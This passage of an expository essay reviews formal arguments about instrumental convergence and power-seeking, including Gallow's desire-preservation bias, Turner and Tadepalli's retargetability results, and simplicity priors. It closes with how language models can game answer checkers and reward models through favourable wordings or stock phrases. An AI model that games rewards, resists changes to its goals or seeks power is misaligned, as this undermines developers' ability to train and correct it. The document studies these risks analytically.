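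Even with a fixed list, ignorance leaves some choices undecided. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of power over n outcomes. The agent can rule out one outcome of its choice and face an even lottery over the rest. Or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/(n + 2), leaving each of the others at 1/(n + 2). For n = 10, the expected utilities are:

| Utility function | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
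|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. Distributions that meet all three of Tarsney's conditions can come arbitrarily close to producing only the first type of agent, or only the second. So no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents tend to choose under every such distribution. If the utilities are independent and uniform, the averages are 0.55 for ruling out an outcome and 0.57 for favouring one, but ignorance doesn't imply that the utilities are independent and uniform.

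Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any utility function makes such power attractive, unless the agent already expects a very good outcome or the attempt has serious downsides. He thinks convergence may predict little if even the strongest agents have limited power and seeking it carries great risks. He also notes that absolute power may be impossible if one divides outcomes finely enough.

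He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are random or nearly random. For example, these systems might have values that predictably discourage them from seeking power.

### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes stronger assumptions and reaches more sceptical conclusions. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires assign a number to each "world", a complete description of how things might turn out. He takes these desires to be random, assuming that each world's number has the same expected value, is as likely to be above this mean by a given amount as below it, and is independent of the others.

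Gallow also has to decide how much a world describes. In what he calls a small-world decision, two different acts can lead to the same world. In a grand-world decision, different acts always lead to different worlds, because each world's description includes at least which act Sia chose. He prefers grand worlds, since a real agent might care about the act itself. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to take a break to seize resources, even if the resources would help later.

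A grand world resembles a Pac-Man state with a log of his moves, and it has a similar effect. Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts in a single decision. In a grand-world decision with n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being the best, because it has an even chance of beating any given rival, and if it beats some of them, it is more likely to beat the rest. With three acts, this probability is at least 25%.

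Within these limits, Gallow finds three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers follow normal distributions with the same mean and spread, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/√k for an act that leads to k worlds with equal probability. A larger spread makes an act more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. Random selection among a million deaths made dying less likely to be optimal for the same reason.

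The measure depends on the list of worlds. If act A leads to one world for certain, while acts B and C each lead to one of two worlds by coin toss, then A is the best act with probability 37%, and B and C with 32% each. If A's result is instead described in more detail, as four equally likely worlds with independent values, the probability that A is best falls to 30%, although the act is the same.

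Another bias favours desire preservation. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or accept new desires that will make her choose a. In the grand-world version, she could end up in three worlds, and she can reach two of them only by keeping her desires. If the values of the three worlds are IID, keeping her desires is best with probability 2/3.

The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If Sia can take a prize today or wait for one of four others, she will probably wait, because she would take today's prize only if it were better than all four. Gallow stresses that this is different from a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a 1/6 chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of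 them begin with roulette. If every plan is equally likely to be the best, she will probably start playing, although playing all ten rounds gives her only a 16% chance of survival.

He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that creating a superintelligence leads to existential catastrophe by default.

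The independence condition is hard to defend as a description of real desires. An agent that values one world usually values a nearly identical world almost as much. When all deaths have similar rewards, as in the earlier calculation with bounded bonuses, having a million variants of death hardly changes the probability that death is optimal. Assuming independence over grand worlds rules out such similarities, which affects Gallow's sceptical results as much as Turner's.

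Gallow assumes that AI systems will have random desires only for the sake of argument, because Bostrom's reasoning seems to need that assumption. He considers it reasonable to think that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary. He ends his paper by calling for empirical work on which desires, if any, AI systems are likely to have.

### What agents want and what they do

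Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from a claim about goals to a claim about agents, which Thorstad (2024) separates in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents will therefore try to get those things. Gallow illustrates the same distinction with himself. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

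*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of all the others. An argument that agents would disempower humanity has to show that they would find the consequences acceptable, and it isn't enough that power is useful for many of their goals.

The theorems about Markov decision processes (MDPs) avoid part of this objection. A reward function in an MDP covers everything the agent cares about, so an optimal policy already accounts for the downsides of its actions, and the theorems therefore describe what optimal agents do. But this makes the choice of distribution over reward functions harder to defend. A complete reward function has to specify how much the agent minds each side effect, and a list of tasks that someone might give an agent, such as making paperclips or calculating π, provides no distribution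 over that.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal, such as making its achievement more probable. These informal arguments don't define promotion, whereas in an MDP one can compare the optimal values of two actions directly.

### Blocks, features and short programs

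Someone who considers IID rewards unrealistic can choose a more structured class, and the choice matters a great deal. For example, suppose Pac-Man can reliably reach any of a million deaths and ten other outcomes, and maximises average reward. In the table, the "kinds" are death and the ten other outcomes, and each kind has a base reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Rewards | Probability that death is optimal |
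|---|---|
| IID over all endings | 99.999% |
| The base reward of the ending's kind | 9% |
| The base reward plus twenty pellet weights that vary the reward only among deaths | 14% |
| The base reward plus the same twenty weights, with every pellet combination available for every kind | 9% |

In the last two rows, the final screen shows which of twenty pellets Pac-Man has eaten, and each eaten pellet adds its own weight, between −0.01 and 0.01, to the reward. Of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations, the best contains exactly the pellets with positive weights, which add 0.05 on average. If only the death screens vary this way, death becomes slightly more likely to be the best outcome. If the screens for all outcomes vary this way, the best combination adds the same amount to each, so death gains no advantage.

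In the third row, all one million deaths have different rewards, yet Pac-Man usually survives. This reward function distinguishes as many endings as the one in the first row, but it uses twenty weights instead of a million independent numbers.

ofer proposed giving simpler reward functions more weight, as a simplicity prior does. One version gives a program of L bits in a chosen programming language a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. ofer argued that very few of the reward functions that depend on the action log have short descriptions, and a count supports this. There are 2^1000 possible logs of 1,000 left-or-right moves, so there are 2^(2^1000) reward functions that assign each log a reward of 0 or 1. Fewer than 2^1000 of these functions can have a program shorter than 1,000 bits.

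This doesn't answer Turner's reply, since a program that gives a reward if the log begins with "left, left, right" is still short. The relevant comparison is between simple reward functions that depend on the log and simple ones that don't, whereas ofer's ratio compares simple reward functions for the log with all reward functions for the log.

That comparison depends on which variables short programs tend to read. Suppose the state has a billion variables, 1,000 of which make up the log, and each reward function reads one variable chosen at random. Then only one reward function in a million depends on the log. For this class, ofer is right that a tiny log should hardly affect most objectives, although he was wrong about IID rewards. But a short program can also loop over the whole state and add up all the variables, including those in the log.

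Which reward functions count as simple also depends on the programming language, much as which distribution counts as uniform depends on the list of outcomes. For example, rewards for the log are simple in a language with a built-in command for reading the log. Adding an interpreter lets a program run in another language, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of the interpreter. But if the interpreter is 100 bits long, the weight of a reward function can still change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

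Turner has a more general argument that simplicity can't rule out power-seeking. Take a program for a reward function that makes the agent walk into the ghost. Add a few lines that swap the rewards of death and the cherry, and the new program makes the agent survive. If the extra lines take c bits, the new reward function has at least 2^(−c) times the weight of the old one. Adding this up over all such functions gives

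P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^(−c) × P(not power-seeking).

If c = 15 and every reward function belongs to one group or the other, the power-seeking functions have a total probability of at least 0.003%. Turner thinks the true figure is much higher, because many different swaps would work and many power-seeking functions have short programs of their own.

The size of c depends on how the program specifies the permutation. Naming an arbitrary picture on a 100,000-pixel screen with 256 colours takes 800,000 bits, so a program that names two arbitrary screens to swap them has to be long. In Turner's proof, the program instead searches through all permutations until it finds one with the right properties. This program is short, but it has to include the rules of the game, unless the language already provides them.

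In the game with three outcomes, a few extra lines of code can also swap the reward of death with that of the best outcome, which turns a reward function that favours survival into one that favours death. The argument therefore shows that a simplicity prior gives both kinds of reward function some probability, but not which kind gets more.

Turner also recognises a limit to swapping rewards between states when designers build rewards from features. In the situations his theorems cover, most permutations of such a reward function favour power-seeking, but the permuted function may no longer be a combination of the same features. For example, a designer who can only choose the reward for each pellet can't swap the rewards of two particular screens.

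### Training that can aim at different outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli deal with this limit by permuting whatever settings the decision-maker has. They also drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. Their decision-maker takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function or a list of prices, and chooses an outcome from set A or set B with some probability. The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every θ that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. In that case, at least as many permutations of each θ make B more likely as make A more likely.

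If each of n permutations turns parameters that favour A into parameters that favour B, no two permutations produce the same parameters, and the results stay within the set under consideration, then at least n times as many parameters in that set favour B as favour A.

Many procedures meet this condition. One that picks an outcome at random favours the larger set whatever its parameter is. Another is a learner that tries the five first moves in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, estimates their rewards and picks the move with the highest estimate. It prefers the other four moves to "down" for most reward functions, by a ratio of at least 4 to 1. A procedure that always moves down isn't retargetable.

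Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether a trained player will leave the first room of the game. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so a player that maximises an arbitrary reward based on the final screen tends to leave. This argument relies on counting screens, so it depends on which screens one treats as distinct.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider rewards based on the player's final inventory, with one weight for each of four kinds of item. These rewards depend on very little of what is on the screen. In the first room, the player can finish with nothing or with a key. If the training algorithm can explore three more rooms, the player can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They argue that if the player stays for the key, swapping the weights of the key and the sword will make it leave the room. Their list of inventories implies an even stronger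 tendency to leave. They assume that all weights are positive, so a sword and a key together are always worth more than a key alone, and an optimal player would always leave. If all the weights were negative, swapping them would give the player no reason to pick anything up.

The quality of the training matters. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever weights are chosen. Go-Explore, a later algorithm built to explore thoroughly, probably can learn to leave it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, because people want algorithms that can learn many tasks.

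Retargetability still leaves open which permutations to consider. With a million deaths, permuting the rewards of individual endings favours death, but permuting the rewards of the eleven kinds of outcome favours survival by 10 to 1. If we allow only reward functions that treat all deaths alike but still permute individual endings, no permitted permutation can change the reward of death, so the theorem implies no tendency in either direction. The theory's advantage is that θ can be something an engineer actually sets, so we can find out which values engineers use.

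Turner and colleagues had already warned that a reward function may not describe what the trained agent pursues. Turner and Tadepalli explain that reward changes the network during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will maximise reward in new situations. They speculate that different rewards would still produce different internal goals, in which case training could be retargetable even if the goals don't match the rewards. Under this view, a distribution over rewards is only indirect evidence about agents' goals.

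### Rewards in use

Programmed scores usually depend on a few events, so the reward is the same for enormous numbers of different screens. Pac-Man gives points for eating pellets and ghosts, and *Montezuma's Revenge* gives them for collecting items, opening doors and finishing the level.

The same is true of automatic answer checkers, which developers use to train language models on problems with definite answers. A checker might give 1 if the final answer to a math problem is right and 0 if it isn't. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, and the checker sorts them into two blocks.

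A language model comes closer than Pac-Man to the situation in Turner's googolplex remark. It can choose directly among a vast number of texts, and its state is the text so far, a complete log of its output. If every text had an independent reward and the limit were 1,000 tokens, the best text would use the full length with probability 99.999%, because almost all texts do. A checker that scores only the final answer creates no incentive to use the full length, because all correct texts get the same reward.

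Even a checker can separate texts that a reader would consider equivalent. If it compares the answer with "1/2" character by character, it will reject "0.5", and the two answers will differ in reward as much as a right and a wrong answer do. The model's representation of the text is detailed enough to distinguish the two forms, so the model only has to learn which one the checker accepts.

Developers also use learned reward models, which are neural networks that predict people's preferences. A common method gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer x to answer y at

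1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Training adjusts the network's scores to fit the choices people made between pairs of answers. Unless the data include paraphrases, this method does not directly require two wordings of the same answer to have equal scores.

Whether such differences matter depends on how hard the agent searches for high scores. Suppose a good answer scores 1 point more than a bad one on average, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. Suppose also that rewording either answer changes its score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one wording of each, the bad answer scores higher less than 1% of the time. But the highest-scoring of a million wordings of the bad answer would be about 1.5 points above that answer's average, and so would outscore a typical wording of the good answer.

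If the search tries as many wordings of the good answer, that answer also gains 1.5 points and stays ahead. As with the Gaussian bonuses for deaths, the danger comes from unequal variation. If rewording changes the scores of bad answers by 0.4 and those of good answers by only 0.1, the best bad wording typically overtakes the best good one after 1,000 to 2,000 attempts at each.

Regular differences in score are easier to exploit than random ones. A wording that scores well by chance in one answer doesn't help the learner with the next question. But suppose a stock phrase adds 0.1 to the score of any answer, and the model happens to use it in 100 of 10,000 training answers. The average score of those 100 answers has a standard error of only 0.03, so the effect is detectable, and training can lead the model to use the phrase routinely. A developer can tell the two cases apart by making the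 same change of wording in answers to many different questions and checking whether the score moves the same way each time.
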